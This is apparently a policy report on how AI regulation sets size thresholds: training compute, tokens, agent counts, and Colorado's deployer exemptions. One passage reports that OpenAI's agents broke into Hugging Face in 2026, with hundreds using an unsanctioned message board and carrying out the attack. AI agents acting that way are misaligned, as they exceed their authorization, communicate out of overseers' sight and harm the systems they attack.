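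The choice also affects deployers, so a drafter needs to say whether a deployer's total includes the original developer's training. Suppose a lender takes a model that required 2 × 10^26 operations to train and uses another 10^23 to fine-tune it on old loan files. The lender is at a thousandth of a 10^26 threshold if the law counts only its own training, but if the law adds the developer's training, the lender is over the threshold and could owe the same duties as a frontier developer.

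### The European and American thresholds

California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Center for Data Innovation compares their tests with the EU's:

| Law | Training compute | Revenue test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations | None |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | $500 million for the strictest rules |
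| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California since the March 2026 amendments | Same as California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California |

In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

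The three states apply their strictest rules only to developers that exceed both a computing threshold and a revenue threshold. A start-up that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations but has no sales is a frontier developer, but the strictest rules do not apply to it until its revenue passes the threshold. A company with $5 billion in revenue is exempt from the law entirely if none of its models exceeds 10^26 operations. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces as it puts SB 53 into practice.

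The Center for Data Innovation sees no strong technical basis for either number. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, introduced the 10^26 threshold when no model on the market had crossed it.

Heim and Koessler defended compute thresholds in 2024, but only as a first filter. Training compute roughly tracks a model's capabilities, and a regulator can check it early and cheaply, but it is a poor indicator of whether a particular model is dangerous. They therefore wanted the threshold to trigger notification and testing, with the required safeguards depending on the test results. The EU's presumption largely follows this pattern. A law that required costly safeguards based on compute alone would impose them on harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

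### More models cross the threshold each year

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed each threshold. It projects the world's total supply of AI computing, assumes that 30–40% of it will go to training released models, and divides that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023.

| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
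|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The two forecasts are not fully independent, because both rely on Epoch AI's database, where many compute figures are outside estimates. Neither forecast gives the number of regulated models. Some models will never be on sale in the EU or the US, while firms that modify existing models could add to the total.

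Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the largest training run. A law covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This would keep a regulator's workload steady, but a model would no longer be covered once a rival trained a much bigger one, even if it could still break into hospital computers.

### Capabilities sink below it

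Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability, and then fitted this relationship:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more computing, and b is the quality of the training method. The researchers estimated k from three families of Llama models, each of which used one method at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. At that rate, a capability that requires 10^26 operations today will require 10^25 in about 15 months.

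The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because the three Llama families gave different values of k:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until a 10^26 capability costs 10^25 |
|---|---|
| None (low end of the range) | Never |
| 2-fold | 40 months |
| 6-fold (central estimate) | 15 months |
| 50-fold (high end of the range) | 7 months |

Ho and colleagues also assume that efficiency gains are equally large at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains why they may not be, with the invented example of a technique that saves 10% at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. If many techniques work like this, smaller training runs benefit less, and it will take longer than the central estimate suggests before developers can reach a given capability with less computing power than the threshold.

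By late 2026, developers were training frontier models with less computing power than the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on December 4 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations, and some far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure includes post-training, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*. A commenter replied there that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed 10^26. If so, the company remains a frontier developer under California law, even though most of its new models do not count as frontier models.

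McCandlish also said that outsiders generally overestimate how much computing Claude models need. If the same is true of other developers, the forecasts for 10^26 are too high. AI companies usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, so a regulator can't rely on public estimates to determine who has crossed a threshold.

A fixed threshold can become both too broad and too narrow. By 2028 it may cover dozens of models that nobody considers advanced, while a newer and more efficient model with dangerous abilities stays below it. Raising the threshold would fix the first problem but worsen the second. The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law and take efficiency gains into account. SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment.

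Pre-training loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text before any post-training, is one measure that would keep up with better methods. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested that AI companies use it to set common limits on their own progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers it an excellent research tool but warns that it has drawbacks as a basis for limits, including that it doesn't capture what a model learns in post-training, such as how to write code and solve science problems.

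### How developers can stay below a threshold

Heim and Koessler considered training compute hard to get around, because a developer that uses less of it usually ends up with a weaker model. This is true if the developer changes nothing else, but there are four main ways to make up for the loss:

- **Smaller base models.** A developer with an efficient method can stop at 9 × 10^25 operations and still match last year's best model.
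- **Distillation.** A small model learns from the answers of a large one and inherits much of its ability at a fraction of the cost. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed them.
- **More computing at run time.** A model can work longer on each question, which improves its answers without adding to its training compute.
- **Split training runs.** Three runs of 4 × 10^25 operations that build on one another add up to 1.2 × 10^26, but each is below the threshold if the law counts them separately.

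Developers have good commercial reasons for all of these except the last, which makes little sense without a legal threshold. Smaller models are cheaper to run, and customers pay for better answers. Most of the lost coverage will therefore probably result from decisions about cost and not show up as bunching just below 10^26.

Counting all the training behind the final model, as the AI Act's preamble suggests, addresses training split across several runs. Distillation is harder to address. A developer that distills its own large model is still a frontier developer because of the large model. But if another company trains a small model on the large model's answers, that company may never come near the threshold. Adding the large model's compute to the company's total would cover it, but could also cover a university that trains a tiny model on a few thousand of those answers.

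### The dispute over 10^25

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the law's threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish argues that the 10^26 threshold misses capable models, and says that relying on it alone left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

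A federal bill drafted by Anthropic, which leaked to the press in October 2026, treats models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. At the end of November he added that the costs would be harder for small developers to bear than for large ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He puts the leading models at around 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

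*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some safety advocates attacked the draft from the other side, saying it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs as saying that the draft did not contain everything the company would like to see in law.

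Sacks and McCandlish disagree partly about how much computing power leading models take to train. If every leading model takes 10^27 operations, a threshold of 10^25 also covers models far below the frontier. If some take less than 10^26, they are less than ten times above the threshold, and efficiency gains could bring such models below it in little more than a year. McCandlish knows Anthropic's own figures, so his account is the better evidence about Claude, but other companies' models could still be near 10^27.

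Sacks is right that the lower threshold is within reach of a start-up. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, training with 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, and the price will fall as chips improve. But his warning about "most of Silicon Valley" seems exaggerated. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, a threshold of 10^25 covers about twice as many models in 2028 as one of 10^26, and one company may have trained several of them. Most start-ups only build products on other companies' models. The warning would become realistic if the law counted the original developer's compute against every firm that fine-tunes a model, so that drafting choice matters at least as much as the threshold.

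A revenue condition like California's would answer much of the objection about cost, but it would miss developers that release dangerous models before they earn anything. Another option is to impose only light duties at 10^25, such as filing a notice and running a standard set of tests. These cost far less than a full safety program, and developers that sell models above 10^25 in the EU must already do similar work.

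### Measuring the computing that deployers use

Regulators can learn something about deployers from inference compute, the computing used to run a trained model, because it rises when AI agents take over work from staff. A common estimate is two operations per parameter for every token the model reads or writes. If the lender's agents use 50,000 tokens on each of its two million applications, they use 100 billion tokens a year. On a model with 200 billion parameters, that takes 4 × 10^22 operations, or 1/2,500 of the American training threshold. A rule for deployers would therefore need its own, much lower threshold.

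Tokens are easier to count than operations, because AI suppliers usually charge by the token. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a "token tax" to Axios in May 2025, which would give the government perhaps 3% of what AI companies earn each time someone uses a model. Despite its name, this is a tax on revenue, so it brings in less when prices fall. If the lender pays $5 per million tokens, or $500,000 a year, the tax brings in $15,000. If the price then falls by 90%, it brings in $1,500. A fixed charge of 15 cents per million tokens would bring in $15,000 in both cases, but after the price cut it would add 30% to the lender's bill.

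An inaccurate count matters less for a tax than for a threshold. If a supplier fails to count 5% of the lender's tokens, the government loses 5% of the tax. If the same error puts the lender below a threshold, its customers lose all the protection the duty gives them.

#### Who holds the records

The supplier meters each customer's tokens for billing, so a regulator could check the customer's report against the supplier's records, much as the Spanish tax authority compares the two sides of a sale. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log all their computing by workload. In its example, each entry lists the user, model, chip type and chip hours, and customers' use is recorded separately from the company's own research. The log was designed to verify a slowdown in AI development, but it could also show how much each customer uses. The paper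 warns that companies under pressure could get around the basic version, and estimates that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. Some of these records evidently exist already, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company divides its computing.

However, the AI supplier may not know who the real deployer is. If a lender buys finished loan-decision software, the software company buys the tokens, so the AI supplier sees one large customer even though 500 lenders may be using the software. A token rule would have to require the software company to divide its usage among its clients and report each share.

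#### What cheaper models do to the count

Tokens, operations and spending can all change a great deal while the lender decides the same two million applications. The prices here are invented:

| How the agents work | Tokens a year | Operations a year | Cost of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 200 billion parameters | 100 billion | 4 × 10^22 | $500,000 |
| Distilled model with 20 billion parameters | 100 billion | 4 × 10^21 | $50,000 |
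| Distilled model that reasons five times as long | 500 billion | 2 × 10^22 | $250,000 |
| Large model, with a second agent that checks every decision | 200 billion | 8 × 10^22 | $1,000,000 |

A threshold on operations or spending would stop covering the lender when it switched to the cheaper model, although a biased decision would harm an applicant just as much. A threshold on tokens would still cover the lender after the switch, but it has a worse flaw, because a firm close to the threshold could escape the duty by no longer checking its decisions. The lender in the last row uses twice as many tokens because it does this checking.

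The token count also depends on the supplier, because models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. It is a weak guide to harm, too. A studio whose agents write dialogue for video games might use ten times as many tokens as the lender without putting anyone's credit at risk.

#### Open models on a firm's own machines

Anyone can download an open model and run it without a supplier. If the lender does this on rented chips, the cloud company knows how many hours of chip time the lender bought, but not necessarily which model it ran or how many tokens it used. If the lender owns the chips, no outsider has a running record, so a regulator depends on the lender's own logs.

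Looking for the hardware would not help much. Processing all two million applications with the distilled model takes 4 × 10^21 operations a year, which about four A100 chips could supply even at a tenth of their full speed. The 2023 executive order required companies to report very large computing clusters, but a reporting threshold low enough to cover four chips would also cover university laboratories and animation studios.

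A token threshold would therefore cover lenders that rent their agents but not those that run their own, even if both decided the same number of loans. It would also give lenders near the threshold a reason to switch from renting agents to running their own, and a tax on suppliers' tokens would give lenders of every size that reason.

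## Keying duties to the number of AI agents in use

A duty could start at 50 AI agents, or at 50 employees and agents combined. More firms would then owe the duty as they moved work from staff to agents. But legislators would first have to decide what counts as one agent, and two reasonable ways of counting the agents in one computer system can differ by thousands. By comparison, when the U.S. Supreme Court chose between two ways of counting an encyclopedia distributor's staff, the results differed by only a person or two.

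### One support desk, five counts

A hypothetical firm's support desk once had 60 staff, who each handled 48 customer conversations in an eight-hour day, or 2,880 in total. An AI system called Support Assistant now handles all of these conversations. For each one, it starts a new copy of the same software, which runs for three minutes and then closes. The copies share three accounts, one for reading customer records, one for sending messages and one for paying refunds.

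| Unit | How the count works | Agents at the support desk |
|---|---|---|
| Running copy | Copies started in a day | 2,880 |
| Named role | Jobs the firm has defined for its software | 1 |
| Account with permissions | Log-ins that let the software read or change something | 3 |
| Hour of operation | 144 hours of running time a day, divided by eight | 18 |
| Human hours replaced | 480 hours of staff time a day, divided by eight | 60 |

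A duty that started at 50 agents would apply to the firm if agents were counted by copies or by replaced hours, but not if they were counted by any of the other three units.

The number of copies depends mostly on how programmers built the system. If each copy handled ten conversations before closing, the firm would start 288 copies a day, and customers would notice no difference. Named roles are even easier to change, because the firm defines them. One role can also cover the work of 60 people or 6,000, so a threshold of 50 roles would apply to almost no firms.

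Accounts are harder to rearrange because they control what the software can do, but their number reflects a firm's security habits as well as its size. A threshold on accounts would favor a careless firm that gives one account access to everything over a careful firm that gives each task its own account with narrow permissions.

If a rule counts hours of operation, a firm can't lower its count by having one copy do the work of ten, one task after another, because the total running time stays the same. But if a faster model needs only 90 seconds per conversation, the desk's count falls from 18 to nine even though it serves as many customers as before.

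The number of human hours that AI agents replace comes closest to what a headcount used to measure, and it stays at 60 regardless of how the software works. Unlike the other figures, it does not appear in any computer log.

### Why better technology won't settle the unit

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an AI assistant to fix a slow internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small open-source models. The assistant and its copies could count as 18 agents because each has its own task, or as one because they start out identical. The other models could count as separate agents or as parts of the same one.

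Agents are also hard to count over time. A long-running agent may receive a new model, new instructions and new memories until nothing of the original is left. Other agents run for only a few minutes and end before anyone can examine them.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an agent's actions to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which tells agents apart by their goals. A size test that measured work could use a version of thin identity, since it would only need to establish that all 2,880 conversations belong to the support desk's owner. A test that counts agents also has to tell them apart, and researchers can't yet reliably read an agent's goals from its internal workings.

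One proposal is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property and be sued, and its owners would have to disclose who they are. This could help a court find someone to hold responsible, but it would not give legislators a stable unit for measuring a business's size, because an owner could put a whole support desk into one A-corp or split it among 60.

### Identifiers, registries and logs

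A regulator would need records whatever unit it used to count agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers that show whether an interaction involves an AI agent, and which one. Each identifier could link to an "agent card" with details such as the underlying AI system. The paper suggests that governments could use the identifiers to compile statistics on how much agents operate in high-risk settings.

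A second proposal, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), attaches each identifier to an instance of a system, such as a single chat session. The support desk would then need 2,880 new identifiers a day. An investigator could use them to find the conversation in which a refund went wrong, but their number would be a poor measure of the firm's size.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that businesses could speed up the adoption of identifiers by refusing to deal with agents that lack them, but warns that criminals could steal identifiers. Counting is also harder because many identifiers work only within one system. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) calls these local identifiers, as opposed to global ones that work anywhere on the internet. An agent that deals with three suppliers could have a different local identifier at each, so a regulator who added up the suppliers'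 records would count it three times.

Companies can already get products that manage agents' identities and access rights, such as Microsoft Entra Agent ID and WSO2 Agent Manager (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). However, *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that no technical standard covers the whole process of delegating authority to an agent.

Most registries exist to help people find agents rather than to help governments count them. *AgentHub* (2025) proposes a registry where developers could publish and reuse agents, and describes it as work in progress. Agentverse, which is already operating, lists more than 36,000 agents, according to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026). Its search tool returns at most 10,000 results, so that total had to come from a service that queries the registry directly. A listing doesn't show how much work an agent does or which firm it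 works for.

The same paper cites a projection that the number of AI agents worldwide will grow more than a hundredfold between 2026 and 2036. If that is even roughly right, a fixed agent-count threshold that covers only large firms today would soon cover very small ones.

Investigators with access to logs can count agents exactly. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the AI evaluator METR found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). But that count required a special investigation of one incident, and a yearly size test would need comparable records from every firm near the threshold.

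### Bills that come close to counting agents

No bill or agency proposal from 2025 or 2026 appears to count AI agents toward a firm's size. A few would create records that could be used for such a count.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in September 2026, comes closest to keying duties to the number of agents in use. It would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write security standards for organizations that use agents, including tamper-proof logs and a "continuous, machine-readable inventory of all AI agents", as Sabin (2026) reports in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*. The standards would be voluntary for most organizations, but the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. NIST would have a year to write the standards and would need to decide what counts as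 one entry in the inventory.

The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill from July 2026, covers agents that act for consumers on large online platforms. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) quotes the draft's definition, which requires the user to authorize the agent in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), who sponsors the bill, describes a federal registry "for trusted AI agents". But according to Davis Wright Tremaine, the companies that provide the agents would register, so one entry could represent millions of agents.

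Estonia originally planned to let both people and companies register agents, with several agents per person. By October 2026 the government had narrowed the plan to one agent per individual at first (Daily Baltic, *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous*, 2026). Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, objected that registration would not make an agent secure without strong authentication and a way to sign. The cabinet still approved a bill on November 12 (Teige, *Estonia’s Code for AI*, 2026). Critics dismissed the plan as a publicity stunt, according to the Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости (*Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику*, 2026).

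*Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) explains that the Estonian plan only extends the country's existing system for letting someone act on another's behalf, although some press reports presented it as giving AI systems legal rights. A California bill listed on BillTrack50 would go further in separating agents from people by specifying that "persons" in several state laws on public participation do not include AI systems, partly to stop automated submissions from overwhelming government agencies.

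New York's AI Labor Information Act, which passed the legislature in June 2026, would measure the work that AI replaces by requiring yearly estimates of how many employees a firm displaced or hired because of AI, whose hours changed, and how many positions it left unfilled. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) reports that the governor has until the end of the year to sign or veto it. In late August, supporters were still urging her to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

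The support desk shows how little these proposals would yield for a size test:

| Proposal | What it would record about the support desk |
|---|---|
| Stop Rogue AI Act | An inventory in whatever unit NIST chooses, if the firm follows the standards |
| AI AGENT Act | Nothing, because the agents work for the firm and not for a consumer |
| Estonian agent code | Nothing at first, because companies can't register agents |
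| AI Labor Information Act | Up to 60 displaced employees, if the firm is still large enough to report |

The last condition leaves a serious gap. The New York bill applies to publicly traded companies of any size, but to other businesses only if they have more than 50 employees. If the support desk was the whole firm and the firm was not publicly traded, replacing its staff would take it below that threshold, and it would no longer have to report the replacements.

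### Estimating the human work replaced

Even a firm that has to report may not know how many jobs AI displaced. If the support desk had gone from 60 people to 12 while its customers' questions fell by half, it would have lost 48 jobs. Without AI, the remaining questions would have required 30 people, so lower demand explains 30 of the lost jobs and AI explains 18. Under the New York bill, a firm would report employees displaced "in whole or in part" because of AI, and it could probably defend either 18 or 48.

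David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told National Law Review that most AI tools make workers more productive instead of replacing them directly. He named customer support as one of the clear exceptions, so the estimates would be harder to make almost everywhere else. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, suggested that the state get data from AI companies instead of relying mainly on employers. Those data could show how much firms use AI, but not how many people they would otherwise have hired.

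Employers also have little reason to report a high number of AI agents if that number triggers a duty. Giella found that no employer cited AI on New York's layoff notices in the first year, even though doing so would have created no new duties.

A count of replaced workers also misses a new competitor that has used AI from the start to handle 2,880 conversations a day, because it has replaced nobody. Legislators could treat it the same as the firm that replaced its staff by setting a standard time for each task. At ten minutes per conversation, both firms would have the equivalent of 60 workers. But customers may ask twice as many questions when answers are instant and free. Each firm would then be counted as having 120 workers, although neither would ever have hired that many.

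### What the robot-tax debate teaches about definitions

Economists have studied robot taxes without specifying which machines count as robots, but a tax office would need a list of taxable machines before it could apply their results. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) finds that a government should tax robots while today's routine workers are still in the workforce, and stop once those workers have retired. In its model, a robot is anything that does routine tasks in a worker's place. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2023) also finds a case for a tax because robots can increase inequality, though the best rate may fall as automation spreads.

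Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, objected in 2017 that singling out robots was illogical. Airport check-in kiosks, word-processing programs and mobile banking also replace work. A definition based on physical features is easier to apply but excludes most of these technologies. The international standard ISO 8373 describes an industrial robot as a reprogrammable manipulator that moves along at least three axes. A welding arm meets that definition, but a check-in kiosk and Support Assistant do not.

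South Korea avoided this problem in 2017 by reducing a tax credit instead of taxing robots, although newspapers called the reform the world's first robot tax. The government cut the credit for investment in equipment that raises productivity, including automated machinery, by up to two percentage points. A company that wants the credit has to show that its equipment qualifies. With a robot tax or an agent threshold, the company gains by arguing that its equipment falls outside the definition, and the government has to prove otherwise.

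Another approach is to tax lost jobs instead of machines. An earlier version of the New York bill would have taxed companies that cut staff because of AI. This avoids having to define an agent, but the government would have to establish why each job disappeared. The sponsor, Senator Michelle Hinchey, says she dropped the tax because she had no clear answer about where the money would go.

### How firms could get around an agent count

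Most ways around an agent count would be avoidance rather than evasion, because the firm could report truthfully. They would also cost little, since a firm can rearrange its agents and keep serving every customer, whereas refusing a fiftieth employee or closing for a month to stay below the VAT threshold means giving up business. The clusters of firms found just below older thresholds therefore probably understate how many would respond to an agent count.

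The simplest way to lower the count is to merge agents. The support desk could let one copy handle hundreds of conversations, or put all its software under one name. Investigators might then find it harder to trace a mistake, since one agent's log would mix many customers' conversations. The law would have encouraged a less transparent system without reducing the work AI does.

The firm could also stop running its own agents and pay a vendor $1 for each conversation it resolves. The vendor might serve 200 clients from one pool of agents. If the law counted agents where they run, all of them would count toward the vendor and none toward the firm, even though the firm still sets the refund policy. Joint-employer rules offer a model for counting agents at both companies, but the vendor's invoices, which would show 2,880 resolved conversations a day, may be more useful than any count of agents.

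Running agents abroad takes even less effort than moving a call center. The firm has nobody to relocate, and Arbel and colleagues note that a single conversation can involve chips in several parts of the world. A test limited to agents "in the state" would therefore be of little use. As with revenue, a test based on where customers are would be harder to escape, though regulators could still struggle to get a foreign supplier's logs.

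Finally, the firm could relabel its agents as ordinary software. If the law covers systems that carry out several steps with little supervision, the firm could have a conventional program call the AI model separately for each step, or have an employee click "approve" after every conversation. One person would have only ten seconds for each of the 2,880 approvals, too little to check the system's work, but the firm could still claim that a human supervises it.

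A broader definition would cover these arrangements, but also spreadsheet macros and automatic phone menus. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that extending identifiers to all software could be infeasible, because ordinary programs don't have them.

### The case for the measure

An agent-based measure still has an advantage over the alternatives because it tracks the activity that replaces staff. When Support Assistant took over, the desk's use of agents clearly rose while its headcount fell to zero. The desk's revenue might fall too, and it never trained a model, so measures based on revenue or model training could miss the change.

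Legislators can keep much of this advantage without counting agents if they base duties on what the agents are permitted to do. The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* gives examples of limits that an identity could carry, such as allowing an agent only to view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment, or act up to a set amount of money. Chan and colleagues similarly consider identifiers most useful where AI systems can have a large impact, such as by making financial transactions or contacting people.

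For the support desk, duties could depend on permissions like these:

| What Support Assistant may do | Possible duty |
|---|---|
| Tell customers where their order is | None |
| Pay refunds of up to €50 | Keep a record of each payment |
| Refuse a refund or close an account | Explain the decision and let the customer appeal to a person |

Merging 2,880 copies into one would not change the firm's duties, because the merged agent would still need permission to refuse refunds. Buying the service from a vendor would not necessarily change them either, because the vendor's software would need access to the firm's payment system. Many firms should have the necessary records. For security reasons, Davis Wright Tremaine already advises companies to list all their agents, log-ins and network access.

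The firm could also disguise permissions by letting Support Assistant only "recommend" refusals and having an employee confirm each one in ten seconds. A regulator could look for this by checking how often the employee overrules the software and how long each decision takes, which is easier than deciding where one agent ends and another begins.

Permissions also don't measure scale, so a corner shop whose only agent can refuse refunds would owe the same duties as a retailer with five million customers whose agents have the same permission. Legislators who want to spare the shop still need a measure of size, but they can use the number of customers or decisions affected instead of the number of agents.

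## Choosing a measure and drafting the rule

Some duties need no size threshold because their cost already rises with the size of the business. If every firm had to explain each refund its agents refused, a corner shop would write a few explanations a year and a retailer with five million customers would write thousands. Most of the cost of a yearly audit, however, is fixed. A drafter should therefore estimate how much of a duty's cost is fixed, and leave out the threshold if very little of it is.

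### Colorado's exemption and its removal

Colorado has passed one AI law with a size test and another without. Its 2024 AI Act covered deployers that used AI in important decisions about people, such as whether to give them a job, a loan or a home. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems*, a later bill to amend the act, reproduces the act's exemption for small deployers. Those with fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees did not have to run a risk management program, assess the system's impact every year or publish a summary on their website. They lost the exemption if they trained the system on their own data, and even exempt deployers had to explain adverse decisions and let people appeal.

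Colorado's 2024 act never took effect. Its replacement, SB 26-189, applies to decisions from January 2027. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), a trade report, says the new act exempts organizations with 40 or fewer employees, but advises readers to check the number against the enrolled text, the final version the legislature passed. That text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), contains no exemption based on number of employees or revenue. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) also notes that small deployers have no exemption. A lender with 35 employees that relied on the trade report would wrongly conclude that it had nothing to prepare.

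Small firms lose the exemption, but the new act drops all three duties it covered, so the loss burdens them less than it might seem. Deployers must instead give notice that they use AI, explain adverse decisions within 30 days, help people correct their data and keep records for three years. They must also offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Much of this work depends on how many adverse decisions a firm makes. For example, a landlord who uses scoring software and turns down five applicants a year must write five explanations.

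Two earlier bills took the opposite approach and would have exempted more firms. The amending bill would have raised the limit to 500 FTE worldwide, then lowered it to 250 and finally 100. Exempt deployers would no longer have had to let people correct their data or appeal. The other bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning artificial intelligence systems*, would have exempted any business with fewer than 250 employees or less than $5 million in revenue. Although the exemption used "or", this was an AND test, because the duties would have applied only to firms that reached both limits.

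| Colorado law or bill | Size limit for exempt deployers | Could a firm with 40 employees and €600 million in turnover be exempt? |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 act | Fewer than 50 FTE | Yes, from three duties, if it met the other conditions |
| Amending bill | Fewer than 500 FTE, later 250 and 100 | Yes, from several duties, if it met the other conditions |
| Bill with two size limits | Fewer than 250 employees or less than $5 million in revenue | Yes, from the whole act |
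| SB 26-189 | None | No |

Under the new act, a firm's size still affects whether human review is commercially reasonable. The August 2026 draft rules in the Colorado Attorney General's *ADMT Chatbot Act Rulemaking* (2026) list seven factors to weigh together, including the deployer's size and capacity, the extra cost of the review, the harm to the person and the availability of qualified reviewers. The deployer has to prove that a review would be unreasonable. The draft presumes that review is reasonable if the deployer has denied someone a basic need such as housing and the harm is severe and irreversible.

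A flexible standard like this gives firms no number to stay below, but they also can't be sure in advance what it requires of them. An AI-run firm with high revenue might argue that it is small because it has 40 employees, or that none of them is qualified to review a decision. A drafter can prevent these arguments by stating that "size and capacity" includes revenue, and that a firm can't rely on a shortage of reviewers that it caused by cutting staff.

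### When an exemption is worth having

On economic grounds, a legislator should exempt a firm if complying would cost more than the harm it would prevent. Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, analyzed lighter rules for small firms on this basis. When part of the compliance cost is fixed, the smallest firms are the most likely to qualify for an exemption.

Keen and Mintz (2004), in *The Optimal Threshold for a Value-Added Tax*, turned the same idea into a formula for VAT. In its simplest form, which assumes that firms don't change their size to avoid the tax, the best threshold is:

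turnover = (C + δA) / [(δ − 1) × τ × v]

C is a firm's yearly cost of complying, and A is the tax office's cost of dealing with it. τ is the tax rate, and v is the share of turnover that is value added. δ is what an extra euro of public money is worth to society, compared with a euro left in private hands. The formula uses δ − 1 because the tax itself only moves money from private hands to the government.

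Suppose C is €1,500, A is €400, δ is 1.25, τ is 20% and v is 40%. The best threshold is then €2,000 divided by 0.02, or €100,000. If AI halved both costs, the threshold would fall to €50,000.

#### What AI does to the comparison

For other duties, the benefit is the harm they prevent. Suppose a duty costs any firm €20,000 a year and prevents an average of €0.50 of harm per customer. It is worth imposing on firms with more than 40,000 customers. AI affects this in two ways, by letting each employee serve more customers and by doing some of the compliance work. In the last row of the table, AI cuts €12,000 of paperwork to €3,000, while €8,000 of human review stays the same:

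| Situation | Yearly cost of the duty | Customers at break-even | Employees at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 customers per employee | €20,000 | 40,000 | 40 |
| 10,000 customers per employee | €20,000 | 40,000 | 4 |
| 10,000 customers per employee, and AI does most of the paperwork | €11,000 | 22,000 | About 2 |

An employee threshold of 40 is right in the first situation but far too high in the others. A threshold of 40,000 customers stays right until the cost of complying changes, and then it is too high by less than half.

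Compliance costs won't fall equally for all duties. An agent can draft notices and keep logs, but the Colorado attorney general's August draft would bar automated decision technology from assisting in the human review. AI could make that duty more expensive if people use their own agents to request reviews. If 10% of rejected applicants ask for a review today and 50% do so once an agent can file the request, the firm has to pay for five times as many reviews.

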